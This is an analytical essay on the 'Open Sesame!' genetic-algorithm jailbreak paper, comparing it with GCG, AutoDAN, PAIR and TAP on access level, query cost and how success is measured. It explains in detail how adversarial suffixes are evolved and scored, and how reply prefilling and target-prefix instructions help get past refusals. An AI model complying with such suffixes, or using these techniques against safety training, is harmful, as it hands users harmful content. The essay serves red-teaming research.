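# Raz Lapid's "Open Sesame!" jailbreak compared with GCG and later black-box attacks

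## How the Open Sesame attack works and what its authors reported

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023), Raz Lapid, Ron Langberg and Moshe Sipper described a program that finds jailbreaks by trial and error. Using only the model's replies, the program searches for one string of text that can be added after almost any forbidden request to make the model answer. The researchers presented it as, to their knowledge, the first automated jailbreak attack that is both universal (one string works on many different requests) and black-box (the attacker cannot look inside the model).

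Companies build chatbots in two stages. They first train a language model on a very large body of internet text, some of it objectionable. The resulting model will continue almost any text a user starts. They then align it by training it further, on sample conversations or people's ratings of its replies, until it helps with ordinary requests, such as a soup recipe, and declines harmful ones, such as a guide to insider trading. But the model has only learned a tendency to refuse, and an unusual input can make it comply with a harmful request.

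Before mid-2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and the website Jailbreak Chat collected them. Lapid and colleagues point out that good prompts take time to compose, that models react differently to small changes in wording, and that prompts need constant revision because developers keep adapting their defences. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the process with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box attack, in which the attacker uses the model's weights to compute gradients. Open Sesame doesn't use gradients, but it borrows GCG's collection of harmful requests and its target prefix, the affirmative opening ("Sure, here is…") that an attack tries to make the model write.

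Both attacks work on tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A token is often a fragment of a word, and each one has a number in the model's vocabulary, so a program can treat text as a list of integers. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that the attacker adds after an unchanged request to jailbreak the model. The search for a suffix does not reward readability, and the resulting suffixes mix bits of words from several languages with scraps of code. Lapid and colleagues call these "garbage" tokens.

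Lapid was then a doctoral student under Sipper at Ben-Gurion University in Beer-Sheva. He and Langberg also worked for DeepKeep, a Tel Aviv company that Innovation Israel's *deepkeep* entry lists under AI security. Before turning to language models, Lapid worked on image recognition, where he helped develop the three evolutionary attacks that Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues (2023) survey in *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*.

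### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the better ones. In Open Sesame each candidate is a suffix of 20, 40 or 60 tokens. The program fills a population of 10, 20 or 30 suffixes with tokens it draws at random from the vocabulary, and then goes through the same cycle 100 times:

1. It scores every suffix in the population by attaching it to a sample of harmful requests and examining the model's replies.
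2. It copies the best fifth of the population unchanged into the next generation. This step, which programmers call elitism, protects a good suffix from being lost in the breeding.
3. It chooses parents by tournament. For each parent it draws two suffixes at random and keeps the one with the better score.
4. It crosses the parents. It cuts both at the same random position and swaps the tails, which gives two children.
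5. It mutates the children, putting random tokens in place of the old ones at randomly chosen positions.

At the end, it returns the best suffix it has found. All of these steps are standard. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already discussed each component, and they say their contribution is combining them.

A tournament between two candidates is a mild form of selection. In a population of ten, the best suffix enters and wins only one tournament in five. Lesser suffixes win the other four and become parents, which keeps variety in the population. Lapid and colleagues give no mutation rate, so it is harder to judge how much variety mutation adds.

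The skeleton goes back to an attack that Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, built against image classifiers. There the candidates were slightly altered copies of a photograph, and the aim was to make the classifier mislabel it. That program too held tournaments, crossed and mutated the winners, and carried its best candidate over to the next generation. It had an easier life in one respect. The classifier returned a score for every possible label, so the program could watch the correct label's lead over its nearest rival shrink from one generation to the next. It could also stop as soon as the label flipped. Against one well-known classifier, Inception-v3, the median attack on a photograph needed between 1 and 276 queries, depending on how large an alteration the researchers allowed.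 (A query is one input to the target model together with the reply to it.)

### Scoring a suffix from the replies alone

In the 2022 paper, Lapid and his co-authors distinguished a "light" black box, which returns scores, from a "dark" one, which returns only the final answer. Open Sesame assumes the dark kind, in which the attacker sees the model's written replies but no probabilities, so the attack needed a new scoring function.

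GCG judges a suffix by the probability the model gives to the target prefix. Write $x_{\text{user}}$ for the request, $x_{\text{adv}}$ for the suffix, $\|$ for joining the two end to end, and $y_{\text{target}}$ for the target prefix. The quantity to minimise is then the negative log-likelihood of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{white-box}} = -\log \text{LLM}(y_{\text{target}} \mid x_{\text{user}} \,\|\, x_{\text{adv}})$$

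This number falls as the affirmative opening becomes more probable, even while the model keeps refusing. An attacker who can read it can therefore tell whether changing one token helped, whereas an attacker who sees only the text gets another refusal and cannot tell whether "Sure" had a one in ten or a one in a million chance of appearing.

Lapid and colleagues put resemblance in the place of probability. They pass both the model's reply and the target through a text embedder, a separate and much smaller model that turns a passage into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Then they take the cosine similarity of the two vectors, that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and lies near 0 when they have little in common. With a minus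 sign in front, so that lower is still better, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{black-box}} = -\frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

where $u$ is the embedder's vector for the reply that the model writes to the request and suffix together, and $v$ is its vector for the target. The attacker can run the embedder without sending anything further to the target model, so the comparison costs no extra queries.

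Lapid and colleagues aimed for an affirmative opening phrase. They considered targeting one specific harmful answer but decided against it, because most requests have many good answers and there is no reason to prefer the one the attacker wrote. To help the model, they instructed it to begin with the affirmative phrase if it knew the answer and with a denial if it did not, a device they took from handwritten jailbreaks.

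Similarity to a target response guides the search less precisely than the target's probability does. Each target in the dataset restates its request after "Sure, here is". A refusal that also restates the request ("I cannot write a guide to…") therefore shares most of the target's subject matter, and an embedder that tracks general meaning may well place the two close together. The search then has to rely on the remaining differences between them.

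Averaging helps with this and also makes the suffix universal. In each generation, the program scores a suffix on 50 requests drawn at random from the training set and takes the mean loss. A suffix that works on one request and fails on the other 49 gets a poor score. The program draws a fresh sample every time it scores a suffix, so even the elite suffixes are tested on new requests in each generation and can lose their place. Scoring on the whole training set of some 350 requests would be more exact but would take about seven times as much computation.

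The number of queries follows directly. With a population of 10, a run takes

$$10 \text{ suffixes} \times 50 \text{ requests} \times 100 \text{ generations} = 50{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

and populations of 20 and 30 take 100,000 and 150,000. About a fifth of those queries go to survivors that the program has already scored at least once. A run with a population of 10 therefore tries at most 802 different suffixes, 10 at the start and 8 more in each of the 99 generations after that. The largest runs try about 2,400.

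### The experiments and their results

Lapid and colleagues attacked two open models, LLaMA2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, each with about 7 billion parameters. Meta had aligned LLaMA2-7b-chat with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of replies. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned LLaMA on roughly 125,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, without RLHF.

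The requests came from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. Lapid and colleagues used 70% of them to evolve the suffixes and held out the other 30% for testing. They made the split twice, with different random seeds, and averaged the results. They tested three embedders (BGE, MPNet and MiniLM), three population sizes and three suffix lengths, for a total of 27 settings per model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the reply began with the target prefix and contained none of a short list of refusal phrases.

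| Embedder | Vicuna-7b, average ASR | Vicuna-7b, lowest to highest | LLaMA2-7b-chat, average ASR | LLaMA2-7b-chat, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 94.0% | 92.3–98.4% | 98.6% | 97.8–99.7% |
| MPNet | 95.5% | 92.3–97.4% | 98.7% | 97.8–99.4% |
| MiniLM | 95.0% | 90.7–98.1% | 97.8% | 95.5–99.0% |
| No suffix | 0.6% | – | 16.3% | – |

Two of the printed averages do not match the rows above them. The nine Vicuna settings average 95.0% under BGE, not the printed 94.0%, and 94.3% under MiniLM, not the printed 95.0%. These errors are harmless, and correcting them makes it even clearer that the choice of embedder hardly mattered, although Lapid and colleagues single out MPNet as consistently the best. MPNet's lead on LLaMA2 is 0.1 percentage points, while a single request changes the ASR by about 0.3 points because the two test sets together hold only about 300 requests.

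Population size mattered no more than the embedder. Averaged over all embedders and lengths, the success rates for populations of 10, 20 and 30 were 94.8%, 95.4% and 94.7% on Vicuna, and 98.2%, 98.3% and 98.5% on LLaMA2. Increasing the number of queries from 50,000 to 150,000 therefore brought practically no improvement.

Longer suffixes did no better than short ones, and if anything the shortest did best. For suffixes of 20, 40 and 60 tokens, the LLaMA2 settings average 98.9%, 97.7% and 98.5%, and the Vicuna settings average 96.2%, 94.3% and 94.4%. Lapid and colleagues suggest adjusting a model's sensitivity to longer prompts as one possible defence. These figures give that idea little support, since short suffixes work just as well.

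The attack raised the share of requests Vicuna complied with from about 0.7% to 95%, but it is less clear how much of this increase came from the evolutionary search. The smallest runs tried about 800 strings of 20 tokens, a tiny fraction of those possible, and did as well as runs that tried three times as many. The search may be efficient and have reached its best result early, or working suffixes may be common enough that a modest number of random strings would have included a good one. A plot of the ASR by generation or a test of random suffixes of the same length would help to decide between these explanations, but Lapid and colleagues published neither. They write that optimising a suffix takes more than adding random tokens, but they infer this from how the suffixes performed on other models, and their only baseline is the request with no suffix.

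Lapid and colleagues do not say whether the runs without a suffix also included the instruction about how to begin the reply. If those runs did, the suffix accounts for the whole rise in the table; otherwise, some of the rise may come from the instruction.

Unexpectedly, LLaMA2, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had a higher ASR than Vicuna both with and without the suffix. Without the suffix, it began its reply with the target prefix on 16.3% of requests. Lapid and colleagues conclude that LLaMA models seem less robust than Vicuna models. They don't explain the 16.3%, and because the ASR depends so heavily on the first words of a reply, the figure may reflect how LLaMA2 usually opens its replies as much as its tendency to comply.

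### From preprint to journal article

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper presented the work as a poster at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The journal *Applied Sciences* then received the manuscript on 22 July 2024 and published it on 14 August. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2024) has the same main table as the preprint and adds mostly explanation. They write that they left out commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard because the companies had invested heavily in resisting attacks and even white-box methods scored low against them. They did not compare their results with GCG's because the two attacks start from such different assumptions. That is a fair reason for not declaring a winner but a weaker one for leaving out the comparison, since GCG's figures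 on the same two models would have given readers some idea of what an attacker loses by not using gradients.

After all the revisions, Lapid and colleagues still say in the caption to their opening illustration that a single prompt undermines the alignment of "leading commercial models" and that the replies shown come from those systems. They should have removed this claim, because they report no test of any commercial model.

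The journal published two referees' reports on Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2024). One referee asked for no changes. The other thought the idea of a universal jailbreak was possibly "too broad and ambitious", given how varied language models' training data are, and asked why the authors had chosen LLaMA2 and Vicuna and what made the results general. The authors added a paragraph on the popularity of the two models and a concession that differences in training data might limit how universal a suffix can be. The referee also asked for a section on how to apply the algorithm to a new model, and the authors replied that the method was generic and could be applied to any language model. They ran no further experiments, and the referee accepted the revised manuscript in the second round.

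## What the attacker must see, and how many queries it takes

Researchers use "black box" for attackers with quite different levels of access, so it helps to sort attacks by what the attacker can observe. With white-box access, which GCG needs, the attacker can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. With score access, the attacker sees the model's token probabilities but no gradients. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the written replies. Anyone who can download a model has white-box access to it. For other models, access depends on what the company's API (the interface through which outside programs use the model) returns. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) sorts its targets similarly, with full access to Llama and Gemma, log-probabilities from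 GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and only text from the Claude models.

### White-box access: GCG

GCG improves a suffix one token at a time, and each change is meant to make the target prefix more probable. The direct method would be to try every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a suffix of 20 tokens and LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, that would mean running the model 640,000 times to make a single change. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to shorten the list. They represent the token at position $i$ as a vector $e_{x_i}$ with one entry for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary: a one for the token actually there and zeros for the rest. The gradient of the loss with respect to that vector,

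$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L} \in \mathbb{R}^{V},$$

then has one number for every possible replacement, and the most negative numbers mark the swaps that should lower the loss most. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. The program computes these gradients and shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each position. For 20 positions this gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It draws 512 of them at random.
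3. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and calculates the true loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss.

The third operation is necessary because a gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a larger change. Over 500 steps, the program makes 512 × 500 = 256,000 evaluations to find one suffix for one request.

Finding a universal suffix takes more evaluations because GCG adds up the losses over several requests. It brings in a new request only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, so each candidate could need up to 25 evaluations and a full run up to 6.4 million.

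GCG's evaluations differ somewhat from Open Sesame's queries. In each evaluation, the model processes the request, the suffix and the target prefix in one pass to calculate a loss, whereas answering a query requires it to generate a reply token by token. GCG's evaluations also run on the attacker's own hardware, where no company can count them.

### Score access: query-based GCG, random search and AutoDAN

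In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) pointed out that GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps. It chooses among them by the loss, which anyone who sees the token probabilities can calculate. They kept this way of choosing but replaced the gradient-based shortlist, since in their view the gradient is a rather weak guide. In one version of their attack, an open model on the attacker's computer ranks random swaps, and only the best go to the target. The program keeps a buffer of good suffixes it has not yet explored and always continues from the best one. A second version needs no helper model. It tries one swap at every position, then spends the rest of the step on the position where the loss fell most. This change to GCG roughly halves the number of queries.

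Andriushchenko and colleagues used an even simpler search. They wrote a prompt template for each model by hand and added a suffix of 25 tokens. Their program changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place and keeps the change if it makes an affirmative first word more probable. It tries up to 10,000 changes and can restart up to ten times. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to about 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. An attacker who can see probabilities therefore loses little by not having gradients.

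*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2023) is the method in this group most like Open Sesame because it also uses a genetic algorithm. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak instead of random tokens, and a language model rewords that jailbreak to make a varied population. Parent prompts exchange whole sentences. The algorithm also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. The resulting prompts are readable, unlike Open Sesame's suffixes.

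The larger difference between "Open Sesame!" and AutoDAN is the fitness function. AutoDAN scores a prompt by the log-likelihood of the target prefix, as GCG does. No step of its search uses a gradient, so an attacker would need only these log-likelihoods, although Liu and colleagues describe their setting as white-box and ran the attack on open models.

Companies can withdraw score access at any time. Around September 2023, when Open Sesame appeared, OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for user-supplied tokens. Hayase and colleagues recovered the missing probabilities by combining other features of the API, at a higher cost per suffix. OpenAI then changed one of those features, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that this disabled the attack and a similar one. For the Claude models, which returned no probabilities, Andriushchenko's group reused prompts from other models or wrote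 the opening words of Claude's reply themselves, which Anthropic's API permitted. Writing those opening words requires more than text-only access, since an ordinary chat user cannot edit the model's side of the conversation.

### Text-only access: PAIR and TAP

An attacker who sees only text can still learn a good deal from reading a refusal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which gives this job to a second language model. This attacker model receives a harmful objective and writes a prompt. The target model answers, and a third program, the judge, decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, states what it should improve, and writes another prompt. The target receives each prompt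 without any record of earlier attempts.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so PAIR sends at most 90 queries per request. They preferred many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round, and the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop in very long ones.

*Tree of Attacks*, by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, extends PAIR with a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards the variants in which the request has changed, and only the rest go to the target. The program carries the ten best prompts into the next round, for at most ten rounds. Against GPT-4 Turbo, removing the discarding step raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4, and removing the branching into variants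 lowered the success rate from 84% to 48%.

Open Sesame has the same access to the target model as PAIR and TAP but uses much less of each reply. A language model can use the reason given in a refusal, but Open Sesame reduces the whole reply to one similarity score. PAIR's attacker model can also draw on its training to write persuasive requests, while Open Sesame's genetic algorithm starts from random tokens. The advantage of the genetic algorithm is that it produces a suffix the attacker can reuse, whereas PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for every request.

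### Comparing the costs

Open Sesame's genetic algorithm takes at least 50,000 queries to find a suffix, and using the suffix takes one more query per request. At 20 queries per request, PAIR uses fewer queries in total for up to about 2,630 requests. All 520 requests in AdvBench would take PAIR about 10,400 queries, roughly a fifth of what the genetic algorithm needs to find its suffix. Someone who wants answers to a few dozen requests would have no reason to evolve a suffix, as long as PAIR works on the target model.

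That condition matters, because the averages that Chao and colleagues report cover only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. A failed attempt uses all 90 queries. If PAIR succeeds on a share $p$ of requests and needs $q$ queries on average when it does, the average over all requests is

$$p\,q + 90\,(1-p).$$

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to their results on 100 requests.

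| Target model | Requests jailbroken | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per request, with failures | Total queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 20 | 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 61 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 89 | about 2,200 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 88 | about 2,900 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | 90 | – |

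Twenty queries per request is therefore a fair figure for Vicuna even with the failures included, but not for the other models. On Llama-2, one of Open Sesame's two targets, PAIR would need about 46,000 queries to go through AdvBench and would succeed on about 21 of the 520 requests. A small Open Sesame run used slightly more queries and produced a reusable suffix with a reported success rate above 95%. The comparison is rough because the two papers count success by different rules. Still, a reusable suffix is most worthwhile on a model where attacking each request separately usually fails. Chao and colleagues attribute the resistance of Llama-2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training.

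TAP reduces this weakness on some models but not on Llama-2. On GPT-4, TAP jailbroke 90% of requests with a mean of 28.8 queries, while PAIR jailbroke 60% with a mean of 39.6. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP jailbroke 60% but used a mean of 116.2 queries per request, and on Llama-2 it jailbroke 4%. Mehrotra and colleagues evidently include failures in these averages, since they report a mean of 60 queries for PAIR on Llama-2, where it never succeeded in their tests.

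Counting only queries to the target also leaves out calls to other models. PAIR calls its attacker model at least once for every prompt and its judge model for every reply. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR's average successful attack on Vicuna still took only 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor and used 72 GB of memory. Open Sesame needs only a small embedding model besides the target, but the target must generate 50,000 replies.

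### Whether Open Sesame was a black-box attack

The "Open Sesame!" attack is black-box by the paper's own definition. In the journal version, Lapid and colleagues rule out even indirect clues such as response times. Other researchers disagree about the label. Andriushchenko and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe the attack as black-box. Mehrotra and colleagues group it with white-box methods that need the target's weights or its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and say that such methods don't work on closed models.

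The attack does depend on the target's tokenizer, since Lapid and colleagues filled their suffixes with tokens from the target's own vocabulary. But calling it white-box for that reason seems too harsh, because the program uses the vocabulary only as a supply of text fragments, and a list from another model could serve the same purpose. Tokenizers also aren't always secret. Hayase and colleagues used OpenAI's when they attacked GPT-3.5.

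Hayase and colleagues also found that a search over token numbers can settle on a pair of neighbouring tokens that the tokenizer would never produce from the text they spell. Someone who runs the model locally can feed it those numbers directly, but a user who types the same text gets a different sequence, and the suffix may stop working. The team guarded against this by converting every candidate to text and tokenizing it again. Lapid and colleagues describe no such precaution, although they print their finished suffixes as text.

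The instruction telling the model how to begin its reply also makes it unclear whether the attack is black-box. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who controls only the input prompt and has no access to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The instruction would fit this definition if it were in the user's message but not if it were in the system prompt, and Lapid and colleagues don't say where they put it.

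The choice of targets is a more serious limitation. Both models had open weights, so Lapid and colleagues could run them without paying per query or risking the loss of an account. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair ASR* that commercial APIs impose quotas and rate limits, and that repeated adversarial queries can lead to warnings or a suspended account. Nobody knows whether an attacker could send a commercial chatbot 50,000 harmful requests with nonsense strings attached and keep the account long enough to finish the search.

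Lapid and colleagues gave the resistance of commercial models as their reason for not testing any, but warned that it might not last. Success on Vicuna is a poor predictor of success on other models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack listed as "Adaptive" reached 100% on Vicuna at its largest query budget, but only 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 9% on GPT-4o. Open Sesame's search needs only text access to a model, but Lapid and colleagues demonstrated it only on open-weight models.

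### The claim to be first

Automated searches for prompts that used only a model's output existed before September 2023. In February 2023, *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) described one for image generators and language models. The program searches a continuous space of word vectors, converts each point it tries into the nearest real tokens, and sends the resulting prompt to the target. A separate model then scores the output. For example, if the goal is pictures of dogs, an image classifier scores how dog-like the pictures are. The program needs no gradients from the target, and it stopped after at most 5,000 prompts on the easier image tasks and 10,000 on the hardest.

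Maus and colleagues had already used two of the main ideas in Open Sesame, searching without gradients and using a separate model to turn raw output into a score. They used them to make an image generator draw dogs when the prompt asked for a mountain, and to make Vicuna-13B respond to a programming question with irrelevant text. These were not jailbreaks, because neither model was refusing anything. Lapid and colleagues cite the paper and describe it fairly. Patrick Chao and Eric Wong, two of Maus's co-authors, later helped write PAIR.

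GCG is the stronger challenge to the claim that "Open Sesame!" came first. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automated attack that produced universal jailbreak suffixes, some of which worked on commercial chatbots to which they could only send text. They claimed to be the first to show that such suffixes transfer reliably to a wide range of models. Whether GCG counts as a black-box attack depends on the definition. Hayase and colleagues recount that the earliest black-box attacks on image classifiers worked the same way, with the attacker building the input on a local model and replaying it against a remote one. By that definition, Zou and colleagues had a black-box attack two months before "Open Sesame!" appeared.

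Lapid and colleagues can claim priority over these two papers only for a narrower result, a universal jailbreak suffix found by querying the target itself and reading only its replies. Maus and colleagues did not attack refusals, and Zou and colleagues needed the weights of the models on which they built their suffixes. "First automated universal black-box jailbreak" is a reasonable description if "black-box" applies to the search as well as the final attack, but Lapid and colleagues should have stated that condition explicitly.

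### Text-only attacks on newer models

Attackers with text-only access can still jailbreak much newer models, using far fewer queries than Open Sesame did. He et al. (2026) re-ran eleven black-box attacks with a limit of 100 calls to the target model per request. Their call averages count each failed request as 100 calls and exclude calls to the attacker model. On GPT-4o, PAIR succeeded on 78.5% of requests with an average of 29.2 calls, and TAP on 85.0% with 27.5. Both did worse on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, where PAIR succeeded on 41.0% and 30.5% of requests and TAP on 58.0% and 22.5%. The best of the eleven attacks averaged a 98.7% success rate across five models with about four target calls per request, but it also made many calls to its attacker model.

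He and colleagues then built their own attack, which jailbroke GPT-5 on 85% of requests within 20 calls to the target. The attack also made about seven calls per request to an attacker model. They counted a reply as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest of five grades, a much stricter test than looking for an affirmative opening. GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by then, so the result doesn't establish how well the attack would work on the latest models.

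Their results also show how much a comparison depends on the number of queries allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, with five calls per request, TAP beat an attack that tries random variations of a prompt, by 60.5% to 43.5%. With 100 calls, the random attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Simple random variation can therefore match a sophisticated search if the attacker is allowed enough tries. This makes it more regrettable that Open Sesame, which used 50,000 queries, did not test random suffixes.

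## What counts as a success, and whether the methods can be ranked

An attack's success rate depends partly on how researchers decide whether a reply is jailbroken. Reading thousands of replies takes too long, so most teams use a quicker test. Open Sesame reports rates of about 95% on Vicuna and 98% on Llama-2, measured by checking replies for a few set phrases after instructing the model to begin with particular words. The GCG and AutoDAN evaluations used different tests, so a higher percentage in one paper doesn't show that its attack is better.

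### Open Sesame's scoring rule

Lapid and colleagues checked only that a reply began with the target prefix and contained none of five refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", so scoring a reply did not require a person to read all of it.

This rule can let harmless replies through. One success that Lapid and colleagues print is Vicuna's answer to a request about poisoning a water supply. It opens with "Sure, here is" and repeats some of the request's wording, but then describes ordinary pest control with a bacterium that farmers use. The suffix had some effect, since Vicuna flatly refused the same request without it, but the reply doesn't do what the request asked, so it is hard to call it a jailbreak.

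The rule can also count harmful replies as failures. The preprint illustrates the attack on Vicuna with three replies to requests carrying the same suffix. Two of them, about credit card theft and a homemade explosive, answer directly, without the word "Sure". Lapid and colleagues present both as jailbreaks, and most readers would agree, but neither meets the written rule.

Nobody knows how often either mistake occurred. Lapid and colleagues print only the start of each reply to avoid publishing sensitive text. They regard this as enough to show that the model "has indeed been breached", but the water-supply reply shows that it isn't always enough.

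### The instruction about how to begin

The instruction tells the model to begin with either "Sure, here is a…" or "No, I don't…", which lets it say whether it has the answer but not that it has the answer and won't give it. The scoring rule then checks for the same words that the instruction supplied, so a model that follows the instruction and continues with something useless still counts as jailbroken.

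In one printed reply to a question about how to manipulate people, Vicuna began "Sure, here is a:", with no noun after the article, which looks like plain copying. It then gave a numbered list that starts with building rapport through shared interests.

Zou and colleagues tested such an instruction without a suffix. Telling models to begin with "Sure, here's" raised the success rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. The rate stayed at zero on two Claude models, while on Pythia-12B, an open model, the instruction alone worked on nearly every request. These results vary too widely to predict the effect on Vicuna or Llama-2.

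This is why the rates without a suffix matter. Lapid and colleagues describe them as "very low", which is true of Vicuna's 0.6% but not of Llama-2's 16.3%. Liu and colleagues tried a well-known handwritten jailbreak on the same model and set of requests, and it succeeded on only 2.3%. It would be odd for Llama-2 to comply seven times as often with no attack as with that jailbreak.

The instruction would explain the 16.3% if the runs without a suffix included it, but the printed examples suggest they did not. All eleven Llama-2 refusals in the journal article begin "I cannot fulfill your request", whereas the instruction called for "No, I don't…". Llama-2 may, however, have ignored that half of the instruction.

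An attack's success rate means little without a baseline, because chatbots can answer many forbidden questions with no attack at all. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) put 390 such questions to commercial chatbots, unmodified, up to 25 times each. GPT-4 answered 46.9% of them at least once, and Gemini-Pro answered 55.9%. Handwritten jailbreaks, with 24 tries per question, scored 35.4% and 45.6%, less than simply asking did. Some of the questions were hardly forbidden in practice, since GPT-4 answered every one about political lobbying.

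### The missing control

Four kinds of run would show where Open Sesame's success comes from. Let $R_{\text{plain}}$ be the success rate for the bare request, $R_{\text{instr}}$ the rate with the instruction, $R_{\text{random}}$ the rate with the instruction and a random suffix, and $R_{\text{evolved}}$ the rate with the instruction and an evolved suffix. The total rise is then

$$R_{\text{evolved}} - R_{\text{plain}} = (R_{\text{instr}} - R_{\text{plain}}) + (R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{instr}}) + (R_{\text{evolved}} - R_{\text{random}}).$$

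Only the last bracket measures what the genetic algorithm adds. Lapid and colleagues report $R_{\text{evolved}}$ and one rate without a suffix, which could be either $R_{\text{plain}}$ or $R_{\text{instr}}$. The two reported rates differ by about 82 percentage points on Llama-2 and 94 on Vicuna, and this difference cannot be split into its parts. Neither the preprint, in its earlier and later versions, nor the journal article includes a random suffix.

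The genetic algorithm returns the best of at least 800 suffixes, so a single random string would be too weak a control. A fairer control would be the best of 800 random strings, chosen on the training requests and tested on the held-out requests. If that string scored 90%, crossover and mutation would have added almost nothing, whereas a score of 20% would make a strong case for the genetic algorithm.

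Lapid and colleagues argue from their tests on larger models that the suffixes are more than random tokens, but their figures don't support this. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, suffixes from the small Vicuna model have an average success rate of 78%, and those from the small Llama-2 average 79%. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the averages are 94% and 92%. The rates depend on the model under attack and hardly on which small model the suffix came from. Random strings could produce the same pattern if the larger Llama-2 were easier to jailbreak.

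The earlier version of the preprint has better evidence on whether the search contributed anything. Suffixes evolved on Vicuna worked on 12.8% to 71.5% of requests to Llama-2, while suffixes evolved on Llama-2 itself worked on 80.7% to 98.0%. If any string of tokens would work, the Vicuna suffixes should have worked about as often. The search therefore probably contributed something on Llama-2, at least in those runs. Lapid and colleagues left this test out of the journal article, which covers transfer only to the larger models.

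### How the tests of GCG and AutoDAN counted successes

Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and they allowed for human judgement. They did not require the instructions to be correct, because models differ in what they know. The water-supply reply would be borderline under this rule. It names a substance and a way of delivering it, but for a different purpose, so most judges would probably reject it.

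Liu and colleagues first used a keyword rule, under which a reply succeeds if it contains none of 28 words and phrases typical of refusals. They attribute this approach to GCG and took most of the phrases from it, which suggests that Zou and colleagues relied on keywords more than their description implies. The rule doesn't require any particular opening, so the two Vicuna replies without "Sure" could pass. But one of Open Sesame's printed successes, a plan for a website, would fail because the list includes "illegal" and the reply repeats "illegal drugs" from the request.

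Liu and colleagues knew that keyword matching misjudges some replies. Some replies contain no refusal but are off topic, and others answer in full and then add a warning. They therefore also asked GPT-4 whether each reply essentially answered the request. The table shows the success rates under both rules on the 520 AdvBench requests. The simpler version of AutoDAN does not swap individual words.

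| Attack | Vicuna-7b, keywords | Vicuna-7b, GPT-4 | Llama-2-7b, keywords | Llama-2-7b, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak | 34.2% | 33.8% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 97.1% | 87.5% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| AutoDAN, simpler version | 97.3% | 95.0% | 56.2% | 58.5% |
| AutoDAN, full version | 97.7% | 91.7% | 60.8% | 65.6% |

On Vicuna, the three automated attacks score within 0.6 points of each other under the keyword rule. When GPT-4 judges the responses instead, GCG loses about 50 successes and the two AutoDAN versions switch order. On Llama-2, the same change raises the full version of AutoDAN by almost five points. AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Llama-2 is large enough to hold under either rule, but the small differences on Vicuna don't show which attack is better.

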